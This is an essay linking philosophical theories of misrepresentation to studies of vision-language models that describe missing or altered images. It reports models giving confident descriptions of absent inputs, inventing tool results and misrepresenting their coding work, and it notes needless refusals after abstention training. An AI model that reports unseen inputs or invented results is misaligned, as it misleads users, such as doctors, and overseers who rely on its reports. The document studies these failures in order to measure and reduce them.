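Pain and Mann accept that predictive processing theorists need a "licence" to speak of content, and they provide one by combining resemblance with a selected-function theory like Millikan's. They treat predictions as signals between levels of the brain, whose content depends on what they must correspond to for the levels to perform their functions. Oddly, their account implies that an action begins with a misrepresentation. When a trained rat is about to press a lever, its brain predicts the sensations of a lever already pressed, and the rat then makes this prediction true by pressing the lever. One could avoid this result by saying the prediction is about the near future.

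*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) proposes that a state represents whatever it would come to indicate better if the animal revised it by learning from prediction errors. Suppose a plastic decoy triggers an animal's duck-detecting state. The animal expects quacking and feathers, and when these fail to appear, it gives more weight to quacking in future. Such revisions make the state a better indicator of ducks, so on this theory it already meant *duck* when the decoy triggered it, and the animal was in error.

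The theory can seem circular, since it explains content in terms of error and error in terms of content. Buckner answers that the animal compares the quacking it expected with the sounds it hears, and does not need to compare its state with that state's true content. But the simpler states used in this comparison must also have content, which Buckner says comes from evolution or basic learning, so the theory still relies on some content that it does not explain through error.

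This theory improves on Hohwy's original proposal because it depends on how learning *would* go. If a hunter shoots a duck as it lands beside a decoy, the duck was still wrong to take the decoy for a duck, even though it never learned from the mistake. The theory helps less if the decoys are so good that no prediction the duck can make would fail. Learning would then not tend to separate decoys from ducks, and the duck's state might mean *duck or decoy*.

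## AI models that describe inputs they were not given

Some vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, describe a picture when they were not given one. This differs from a duck's error about a plastic decoy, because the decoy does send light into the duck's eyes. In a common design, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second component converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches together with the user's question and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by how probable it is given everything before it. If the picture is missing, the language model can still write an answer from the question alone.

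Models allow an unusually clean test of error because the experimenter knows exactly what they received. If an image was left out, any description of it is false as a report of the input. Someone who studies a person's hallucinated churchyard, by contrast, has to rely on the person's report and work out what reached their eyes. An experimenter working with a model can also alter a picture so that it differs from the usual case, then check whether the answer matches the picture or the usual case.

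### Two hundred questions and no pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no images attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and satellite views. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

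The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60 per cent on average. Their replies were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark tests commonly do, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100 per cent. Models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps, but adding a line to the prompt saying that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

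The rate is slightly imprecise because it counts every confident reply that does not mention the missing image, even if the reply does not describe one. The questions also presuppose a picture, so a model might be going along with the user's mistake, although that would not require it to invent a licence plate.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) reported similar figures for 14 models. On 19,004 samples from ten fields, the models answered confidently without relevant visual evidence 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of the time.

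Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations in the loose AI sense, such as a made-up citation or an extra object in a real photograph, because in a mirage the model is also wrong that there is a picture. A mirage is therefore more like what philosophers call a hallucination than like an illusion, although their definition requires an experience and a mirage rate is not evidence of one. Cummins's treatment of the churchyard applies quite well to mirages. If the target is the model's input, the description misrepresents that input, even though there is no X-ray for the description to be about.

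A model that describes an input it was not given (a "mirage") can still answer correctly. Suppose a patient's lungs are healthy but the X-ray fails to upload. If the model replies "the lungs are clear," it is right about the patient, but it wrongly implies that it saw an X-ray. Most benchmarks don't detect this error because they measure only whether the answer about the patient is correct.

### A skew towards disease

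Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without giving it any images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common single results, and some replies gave no diagnosis, but replies that named a disease outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Each prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to commit to one. The experiment shows what can happen when an app sends a prompt saying an image is attached and the image never arrives, but because of the prompt's wording, it does not show how often a model would invent a disease in ordinary use.

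### How much of a score survives without the pictures

To find out how far benchmarks depend on their images, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

MicroVQA, for example, contains 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8 per cent) correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71 per cent. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest mirage scores.

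Asadi and colleagues add that every model got more from the text alone than it gained from the images, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that this is too strong. The model answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions (32 per cent) correctly without images, and the images added almost 37 points. Those counts may come from a separate run.

Random guessing also inflates the mirage score. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so guessing gets about 20 per cent of them right. A model that guessed without images and scored 61.5 per cent with them would have a mirage score of 33 per cent. The effect is larger for yes/no questions, which make up VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks. A model that guessed on such questions without images and got 75 per cent right with them would have a mirage score of 67 per cent. Still, GPT-5.1 did more than twice as well as chance on MicroVQA without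 images, so the text was clearly helping.

#### What the score leaves open

Two models could have the same mirage score of 71 per cent even if one uses every image and the other uses images only when the text leaves the answer uncertain. The score therefore does not mean that a model disregards the image in 71 per cent of its correct answers. A model that can answer without the image may still use it, just as you can say what colour a ripe banana is with your eyes shut but may still look when someone holds one up.

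An answer alone also does not reveal whether the model relied on the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes. That work compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, and uses the comparison as a stand-in label for training probes of the model's internal states.

Asadi and colleagues do not deny that models sometimes use images, and one of their results shows this. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. From the text alone, GPT-5.1 had answered none of the 428 remaining questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects. With the images it scored 67.1 per cent on those questions, so it almost certainly used the images.

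But it scored only 15.4 per cent, worse than guessing, on the 240 questions left from MicroVQA. Perhaps the wording of those questions led it to a wrong option even with the picture. The questions may also just be very hard.

#### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that models can answer without images, researchers usually tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried was lower than when they left out the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in five.

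This means the usual check misses some questions models can answer from text. Asadi and colleagues also infer that models work in two different ways, and that a model acting as though it had an image uses patterns it does not use when told to guess. That may be right, but the extra instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, and the researchers did not look inside the model to see what had changed.

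#### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small, text-only language model with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

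This reflects the benchmark much more than the skill of radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 similar questions. The questions evidently contain patterns that give away many of the answers. The small model also wrote explanations, including descriptions of what the X-rays supposedly showed, that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. So a correct answer, even with a plausible account of how the image supports it, is not good evidence that a model has read the image.

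### Pictures that contradict expectation

Altering a picture is a better way to test how a model uses an image it has been given. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a leg to pictures of birds and mammals and asked five models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12 per cent of the time, and 94.14 per cent of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

The second figure is more informative because it shows that when the models were wrong, they gave the answer one would give without looking. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been spread over several numbers. The models did slightly worse with birds than with mammals, perhaps because a bird's thin legs are harder to see.

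In 2024 the psychologist Tomer Ullman ran a related test, using pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no illusion. An example would be the Müller-Lyer fins drawn on two lines that plainly differ in length. Models often responded as if they had been shown the original illusion. This is nearly the reverse of the human mistake, in which people still see the original's equal lines as unequal after learning that they are equal. A model that calls two unequal lines equal seems to rely on what it has learned about the original drawing.

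*CounterCount* (2026) applies the same method to features such as ears and wheels, and treats expectation overriding visual evidence as a continuing problem. It also criticises a similar benchmark, CDH-Bench, for including ambiguous images. The criticism is fair, because relying on what is usual may be the best available guess when a picture is unclear. The test is therefore informative only if the extra leg is plainly visible.

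These errors are closer to illusions than mirages are, because there is a picture for the answer to get wrong.

### Missing files and broken tools

Models also misreport text, files and the results of tools such as search engines. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, says that earlier models frequently wrote invented tool results as if a program had run. An invented result then becomes part of the text that the model continues from, just as a real one would. Claude Mythos Preview instead said that it did not have the tool. It scored 93.8 per cent on a test of how models handle missing context, compared with 80.8 per cent for the best earlier model.

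Newer models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which another AI model scored the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models did. But on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it declined less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can apparently get better at describing its input accurately without getting better at recognising when it doesn't know an answer.

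OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports a test similar to one with a missing image: the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, the older model misrepresented its work four times as often.

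These are large improvements, but a ratio alone does not show how common the failure still is. A tenfold difference could mean 50 per cent against 5, or 1 per cent against 0.1. Tests with files and search tools also do not establish how often the same models would describe a missing X-ray. However, they make it risky to assume that the 60 per cent rates of late 2025 still hold.

### Confidence when the picture is gone

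A mirage is confident in its wording, as when a model answers "kidney" without a hedge. That wording can differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer. A model may assign "kidney" a probability of only 40 per cent and still give that answer unhedged.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 60 of them are right. It is overconfident by 30 points. To get an overall figure, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same model gives another 100 answers with 60 per cent confidence and 55 are right, the gap for that group is 5 points, and the expected calibration error is

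(100 ÷ 200) × 0.30 + (100 ÷ 200) × 0.05 = 0.175.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, measured this figure after replacing each image with a written description of it. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and now rather old model.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| A written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
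| A new image generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

If nearly all of the first two calibration errors came from overconfidence, the model's average confidence stayed at about 97 per cent while its accuracy fell by 16 points. A good Bayesian estimator would have become less confident.

In the third row, an image generated from a description restored most of the lost accuracy and some of the calibration. This is surprising, because such an image should contain no more information about the original than the description does. Kim and colleagues conclude that lost information is only part of the problem, and that the model needs some visual input to work as it did in training. In line with this, LLaVA was less accurate and more overconfident on text-only exam questions than the language model it was built from.

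They then added a small component that uses the text to infer a stand-in for the missing visual signal. On the exam questions, accuracy rose from 39.8 to 62.2 per cent and the calibration error fell from 0.420 to 0.037. They had trained the component on 2,000 questions of the same kind, so some of the gain may come from practice. Still, the result suggests that a model can fill in a missing input without becoming less reliable, as long as its confidence matches how often it is right.

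### Teaching models to decline

In many cases, it would be safer for a model to say that it can't answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for training models to do this and explains why ordinary training permits mirages.

Ordinary training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that never uses the image has an average penalty higher than the best model overall by exactly

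*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. Suppose the image always settles whether the answer is "yes" or "no". If the two answers are equally common, a model that relies on the question alone pays an average penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, while one that reads the image pays nothing. If 99 per cent of the answers are "no", the difference is only −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.06. When questions give away their answers, training provides little reason to look.

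Ordinary training also pairs every question with the right image, so it doesn't determine what a model should do when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. This would help explain the skew towards disease, since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy.

Their method fills this gap in the training data. They first teach the model to match questions with images. Then they give it each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field, and an image from a different field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline otherwise. "Mirage" has a wider sense here than before, since it includes answers that treat a blank or wrong image as the right one.

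The method reduced the mirage rate on 1,000 new questions in all 15 training runs, which covered ten base models. The rates fell from between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent. The table gives averages over four runs for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
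| Mirages with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusals with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the training's drawback, which is needless refusals. If 5 out of every 100 requests have a blank image and the other 95 have the right one, the training prevents nearly four mirages and adds between 11 and 12 needless refusals. That tradeoff could make sense when a mirage might send someone to surgery, but it might not for an app that identifies houseplants.

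Needless refusals also varied a lot between runs, from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent across the four Qwen runs. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, they reached 44.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent. Developers can adjust the balance between needless refusals and mirages afterwards by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent, and the mirage rate was then 10.3 per cent.

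Mirages can also be reduced without changing the model. Miah and colleagues check how well the image fits the question before releasing an answer, and this check alone lowered the mirage rate to 7.5 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best such filters matched their trained Qwen model on mirages and needless refusals, but the trained model gave more correct answers when the image was valid. Simply instructing the model to abstain when unsure led it to refuse 38 per cent of valid requests.

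The models learned quite specific lessons. Further training on valid images alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages for blank images, but the model still gave mirage answers for more than 90 per cent of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77.3 per cent. But the trained model showed some sign of a more general ability. When Ahmed and colleagues gradually blurred valid images, it declined to answer more and more often, as it should when the evidence gets weaker.

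Wrong images from the same field are the hardest case, and it is not always clear what counts as an error. Suppose a hospital system sends the wrong patient's X-ray and the model describes it accurately. The description is true of the image but false of the patient the doctor asked about. Ahmed and colleagues' main measure does not count this as a mirage. A second measure, which is based only on the reply, does count it if the reply is confident. The untrained models' rates on this second measure are 70.0 to 97.9 per cent. The two measures differ partly in whether the target is the image or what the user wanted to know about.

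Better vision would not resolve every case of this kind. If the X-ray is clear and shows everything the question mentions, there may be nothing in the image to indicate that it belongs to someone else. The model could detect that only from other information, such as a name on the file.

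## Where a model's misreport arises and what it shows about representation

When a model invents a finding on a missing X-ray or overlooks an animal's extra leg, the reply alone does not reveal what went wrong inside the model. A model processes a picture in several stages before it writes anything, and a false report could arise in any of these ways:

- The image encoder did not encode the relevant detail.
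- The encoder did encode it, but the language model did not use it.
- The language model used it, but the reply does not reflect it.
- The model generated some content itself and reported it as seen.

Where a misreport arises matters for repairs, since a better encoder will not help if the language model doesn't use the encoder's output. The location matters less to someone who thinks only judgements can be false, because on that view only the reply is in error and the earlier stages merely cause it.

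### Replacing the picture with a black one

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tried to separate some of these stages by replacing each picture with a plain black one. They tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, for a total of 9,000 cases. In each case they checked whether the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" much more probable, whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model gave a definite answer anyway.

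| Hong and Quan's name | "It is black" becomes likelier | The answer's probabilities change | Reply to the black image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Any | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Hardly | Any | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | An invented answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | A refusal, or a remark that the image is black | 47.8% |

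Hong and Quan have withdrawn an earlier estimate that put visual sycophancy at 75.9 per cent, which had counted more than 4,000 refusals as inventions. They had compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal, and assumed that the reply must be an invention. But a model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a fixed refusal, even when it is itself a refusal. The new figure still depends on the threshold they set for a change in the probabilities, and other reasonable thresholds move it between about 15 and 36 per cent.

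Models also varied widely around the average. Two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 and 98 per cent of cases, while Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy in 72 per cent. In two older families, the larger model invented answers of this kind more often than the smaller one.

Hong and Quan's own data suggest that models encode the picture even in cases of "perceptual blindness". They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell black images from real ones. The probes were right at least 99 per cent of the time in every model, including Molmo2-4B, which produced most of the "blind" cases. The black image changed that model's activations, but the change did not make the model more likely to mention the black image.

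Telling a black rectangle from a photograph is also very easy, so a probe that can do it does not show that the encoder captured how many legs an animal has, or that the model used anything the encoder captured. Hong and Quan now claim only that the model registers that the picture is missing.

### Pictures that make no difference

The language shortcuts are better evidence that a model didn't use the picture, since the answer's probabilities were nearly the same without it. *Mirage Probes* looked for something similar with the real picture present, by comparing two wordings of the same question about it. With one wording, the model gave nearly the same reply with or without the picture. With the other, it declined to answer when the picture was missing.

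Probes of two language models' activations told these cases apart 57 to 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that used only the words of the replies did somewhat worse. The probes found nothing in the image encoder, but this is weak evidence about where the failure arises. The encoder processes the picture before the language model combines it with the question, so the encoder's output should not depend on how the question is worded.

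*Mirage Probes* proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test, that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes form a false picture internally and answer from that. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions about medical scans contain few clues. In one model, those questions made the right answer less probable than a bare "What is the answer?" did. This does not show that the model formed a picture, because text alone can also lead a model to a wrong answer.

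### Signs that do not reach the reply

Two people independently checked 25 visual-sycophancy replies for Hong and Quan and found no hint in 20 of them that the image was black. Someone who read only those 20 replies could not tell that the black image had made "it is black" more probable.

A model can also fail to report its internal confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models photographs of food with four possible names for each dish. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blurring and darkening them, and compared the confidence a model stated with its internal confidence, the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. Ferdous could make this comparison only for Qwen2-VL-2B, because the other model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence.

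Qwen2-VL-2B stated a confidence of about 0.9 whatever the photograph was like. On moderately dark photographs, it was right 92 per cent of the time. Its internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for its stated confidence. Chance would be 50 per cent. This comparison rests on about eight wrong answers. The model gave only about one wrong answer on clean photographs, so the same comparison means very little for them.

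When the photographs were very dark, accuracy fell to 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, but stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and internal confidence by 0.06. The information was probably lost early, in the darkened photograph or in the encoder, and the later stages of the model did not lower its confidence enough to reflect the loss.

A cautious reading of Ferdous's results is that the probabilities help an outsider pick out wrong answers, though the paper's title describes internal confidence as something the models know. Bickhard wanted a system to be able to detect its *own* errors, and these results do not show that the model uses its probabilities to do that.

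### How people tell imagining from seeing

Reporting internally generated content as seen is a failure of reality monitoring. In 2023 Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming published an experiment on how people tell what they see from what they imagine, *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. About 270 people imagined a tilted striped pattern while looking at flickering noise on a screen. On the last trial, without warning, the researchers faded in a faint real pattern, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. They then asked whether a real pattern had appeared. Each person could be asked this only once, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

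When the tilts matched, 41 per cent judged the pattern real, compared with 25 per cent when they differed. In the matching group, people who judged it real also reported more vivid imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the brain mixes the two signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. Suppose the threshold is 10, the faint pattern contributes 7 and imagery contributes 4. If the two match, they add up to 11 and the pattern seems real. If the brain had instead discounted whatever matched the person's intention to imagine, matching patterns should have seemed real less often.

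In a second experiment, the researchers never showed a real pattern, and the people who wrongly thought they had seen one again reported more vivid imagery. A later brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, linked such judgements to the combined strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain.

Strength cannot be the only cue, though. People can vividly imagine impossible things, which *Imagery* raises as an objection to David Hume's view that vivid appearances seem real and fainter ones imaginary. Control is another possible cue, since people can often summon and move their mental images. But Dijkstra and colleagues point out that some images arrive unbidden, and that people can also partly control what they perceive by paying attention. They think the brain has to weigh several cues, none of which is decisive.

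### Putting a concept into a model

Researchers can create a similar problem for a vision-language model by adding content to its activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, did this with six open models. To find a "direction" for a concept such as *dog*, they recorded the model's activations when they asked it to talk about dogs and subtracted its average activations for 50 unrelated words. They then changed the activations *h* at the positions where the model writes its answer to

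*h* + *α*‖*h*‖*v*,

where *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖*h*‖ is the size of the original activations. If *α* is 0.2, the addition is a fifth as large as what was already there.

The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" that were separate from the image. It asked the model to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name that thought. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept as a thought, and did not list it as seen, in 34.7 per cent of 150 trials. It reported a thought in only three of 972 trials without an injection. When the prompt instead asked for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the concept's name only 3.3 per cent of the time, so the injection did not simply make it produce that name regardless of the question.

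The success rate fell from 34.7 to 2.7 per cent when an unrelated object was in view. The model usually named the visible object correctly but reported an injection much less often.

The stronger the injection, the more likely the model was to list the injected concept as something it saw. With the blank image, it did so in none of the trials when *α* was 0.1, in 23 per cent when it was 0.2, and in 51 per cent when it was 0.4. This resembles the human results, but the model's reports also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers deleted the sentence that distinguished thoughts from the image, correct thought reports fell to 10 per cent and the model listed the concept as seen in 65 per cent of trials.

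Asking about the injection before asking what the model saw reduced correct thought reports to zero. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added another direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the question about injection, it named the right concept in 38.7 per cent of trials. This is good evidence that the concept was still available inside the model but left out of its reply. Under a different prompt, adding the same direction produced more "yes" answers but hardly any correct names, and the model kept listing the concept as something it had seen.

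#### Objects that enter through the image

The researchers also took directions from the model's activations for *pictures* of an object and added them at the positions that hold the image. Gemma then reported seeing the object in nearly half of the trials, even though the image was blank, and almost never reported an injection. Random directions at the same positions made it report an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials. Apparently, the model can report a meaningless disturbance as an injection but reports a meaningful one as part of the picture. This is rather like Robinson's laboratory hallucination, because the later stages of the model receive something close to what a real picture would give them.

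The injections also caused errors in ordinary descriptions. For each of 108 photographs, the researchers injected the direction for an object that was not in the picture and asked for a one-sentence caption. Up to 87 per cent of the captions mentioned the absent object when the injection was at the image positions, compared with none when there was no injection. Injecting at the answer positions produced a rate of 5 or 42 per cent, depending on the strength.

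When the researchers asked directly whether the absent object was in the photograph, the model answered "yes" 7 per cent of the time without an injection and 12 to 19 per cent with one. Injecting random directions had a similar effect. A test that asks only yes-or-no questions could therefore miss most of the absent objects that appear in captions.

Only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind, though one of the other models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, could not follow the second prompt. The injections were artificial, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether models' ordinary mistakes arise in the same way. The prompt also supplied the word "thought", so the experiment shows that a model can sometimes sort its internal states into categories it is given, but not that it has thoughts.

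### Do these states misrepresent anything?

It is natural to describe an injected pizza as something the model wrongly represents as being in the picture. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what would justify such a description. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria, each with its own test:

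- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property. To test this, researchers check whether a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
- **Use.** The system uses that information in its task. To test this, they remove the information, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could be wrong about the property for some input. To test for an actual case, they move the pattern towards the truth and check whether the output improves in the expected way.

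It matters that the model's output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50 per cent. If the model starts writing "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a language model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose a probe of the model's activations gives "noun" a probability of 0.2. The true probability is 1, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the probe's prediction is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If researchers change the activations so that the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9, the divergence falls to about 0.11. If the model then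 rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation. Ideally, every suitable probe would agree and no other property would change, but Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate this.

By these standards, the probes for black images and for mirages establish at most that the information is present in the activations. The injection experiments go further by showing that changing the activations changes the report. But they introduce an error, and Harding's test for misrepresentation involves correcting an existing one. To run that test, one could start with an ordinary caption that mentions an absent dog, remove the *dog* direction, and check whether the caption stops mentioning the dog but otherwise stays the same.

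#### Is the possibility of error needed?

Some philosophers leave out the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for identifying beliefs in language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. This is fair, since a model can reach the right answer from a false state.

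But the criterion also distinguishes representing something from merely correlating with it. Smoke carries information about fire, but we don't call smoke from a stage machine a mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing means carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. It notes that Dretske's strict notion of information would rule out misrepresentation, so the argument needs a looser one.

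*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps the criterion. It describes a hypothetical network that almost perfectly follows a simple procedure, one step of which registers whether two shapes are the same. For some pair of different shapes, the network enters the state that normally goes with "same", and this false state helps explain why it then gives the wrong answer.

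### The scanner's mark

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and this scanner prints a mark on every X-ray. A developer trains a classifier on the hospital's X-rays to detect a lung disease. In the training data, every X-ray of a patient with the disease has the mark, and no other X-ray does. The classifier learns to rely on the mark: it goes into an internal state, S, whenever the mark is present, and S makes it answer "disease". Another hospital then starts using the classifier for patients of all kinds.

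| X-ray | Answer | If S means *disease* | If S means *mark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, mark | Disease | Right | Right |
| No disease, mark | Disease | Wrong | Right |
| Disease, no mark | No disease | Wrong | Right |
| No disease, no mark | No disease | Right | Right |

The answers in the middle two rows are false, because doctors take them to be about the patient's lungs. Whether the classifier's internal state, S, is also false depends on how one solves the disjunction problem. On Fodor's theory, S means *mark*, because the disease causes S only through the mark. Neander's theory also favours *mark*, since that is what the classifier learned to respond to. On Millikan's theory, S probably means *disease*, because training favoured S for leading to correct diagnoses.

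Millikan's and Neander's theories apply here only if training can give a model's states functions, as natural selection does for biological traits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the functions relevant to representation can come from sources other than biological evolution. Harding points out, however, that developers often train a model in several stages with different goals. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as training. A large model may therefore have no single training history that determines the functions of its states.

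Harding's tests cannot show whether the model represents the disease or the mark if researchers use only the first hospital's X-rays. A probe for the disease and a probe for the mark would make the same predictions on those X-rays, so researchers could not change the information about one while preserving the information about the other. They need X-rays with only the disease or only the mark, which they could make, for instance, by erasing the mark from a sick patient's X-ray or adding it to a healthy patient's.

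If S follows the mark, the most helpful description is that the classifier detects the mark accurately and uses it to answer a question about something else. Cummins's chess program similarly had an accurate table of the wrong position. This description also helps the developer identify what to fix, since a clearer view of the lungs would not help a classifier that relies on a mark in the corner of the image.

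### Could these models represent nothing?

Harding finds it compelling that models have internal representations, but allows that talk of such representations might be entirely misleading. According to *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, language models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning, although the words seem meaningful and people can gain true beliefs from them. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues more narrowly that, on the more demanding accounts of scientific representation, a network used as a scientific model does not represent its subject, because the scientists who use it do not interpret its parts as standing for parts of that subject.

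Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts rather than directly representing the world, and that people mostly use them to generate fictitious examples of such texts. On this view, an X-ray report that a model makes up is one of these fictitious examples, and it misinforms only when someone treats it as being about a patient. Holt's chilled thermometer was similar, since its reading had no target until someone used it to measure the water's temperature.

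This explains how the reply can be false even if the model represents nothing. It explains less well why the model gives one false reply rather than another. When researchers injected the direction for pizza, the model wrote about pizza. Someone who denies that models represent can say that pictures of pizza produce this direction and that it makes the word "pizza" more probable. But this already connects the model's state to pizza through both its causes and its effects, and a functional theorist will say that a state with such connections, acquired in training for a task, can be wrong about a picture.

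More probing may not end the disagreement. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) cites the philosopher Kieval, who warns against inferring from the success of what engineers call representation learning that networks represent in the philosophical sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider disputes about language models to deep disagreements about language and cognition.

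### What an evaluator should check

An evaluator can test a model's reports without settling whether the model represents anything. The evaluator needs to check the content of a report, preferably by asking for open descriptions as well as yes-or-no answers, because injected objects appeared far more often in captions than in direct answers.

A report also implies something about its source, and that implication can be false even when the content is right, as with the X-ray that failed to upload. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that language models retain the statistical structure of their training data but lose its connection to particular pieces of evidence. A model can therefore write what X-rays usually show without having any particular X-ray to go on.

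A model that has the input may still attribute information to the wrong part of it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested how 11 models connect a word such as "image" in a prompt to the actual image. The models used both the structure of the input and its content, and content tended to matter more when the types of input were very different. A model might therefore attribute something to the image because it is the sort of thing images contain. An evaluator can test for this by putting a fact only in the text, or only in the image, and asking the model where it came from.

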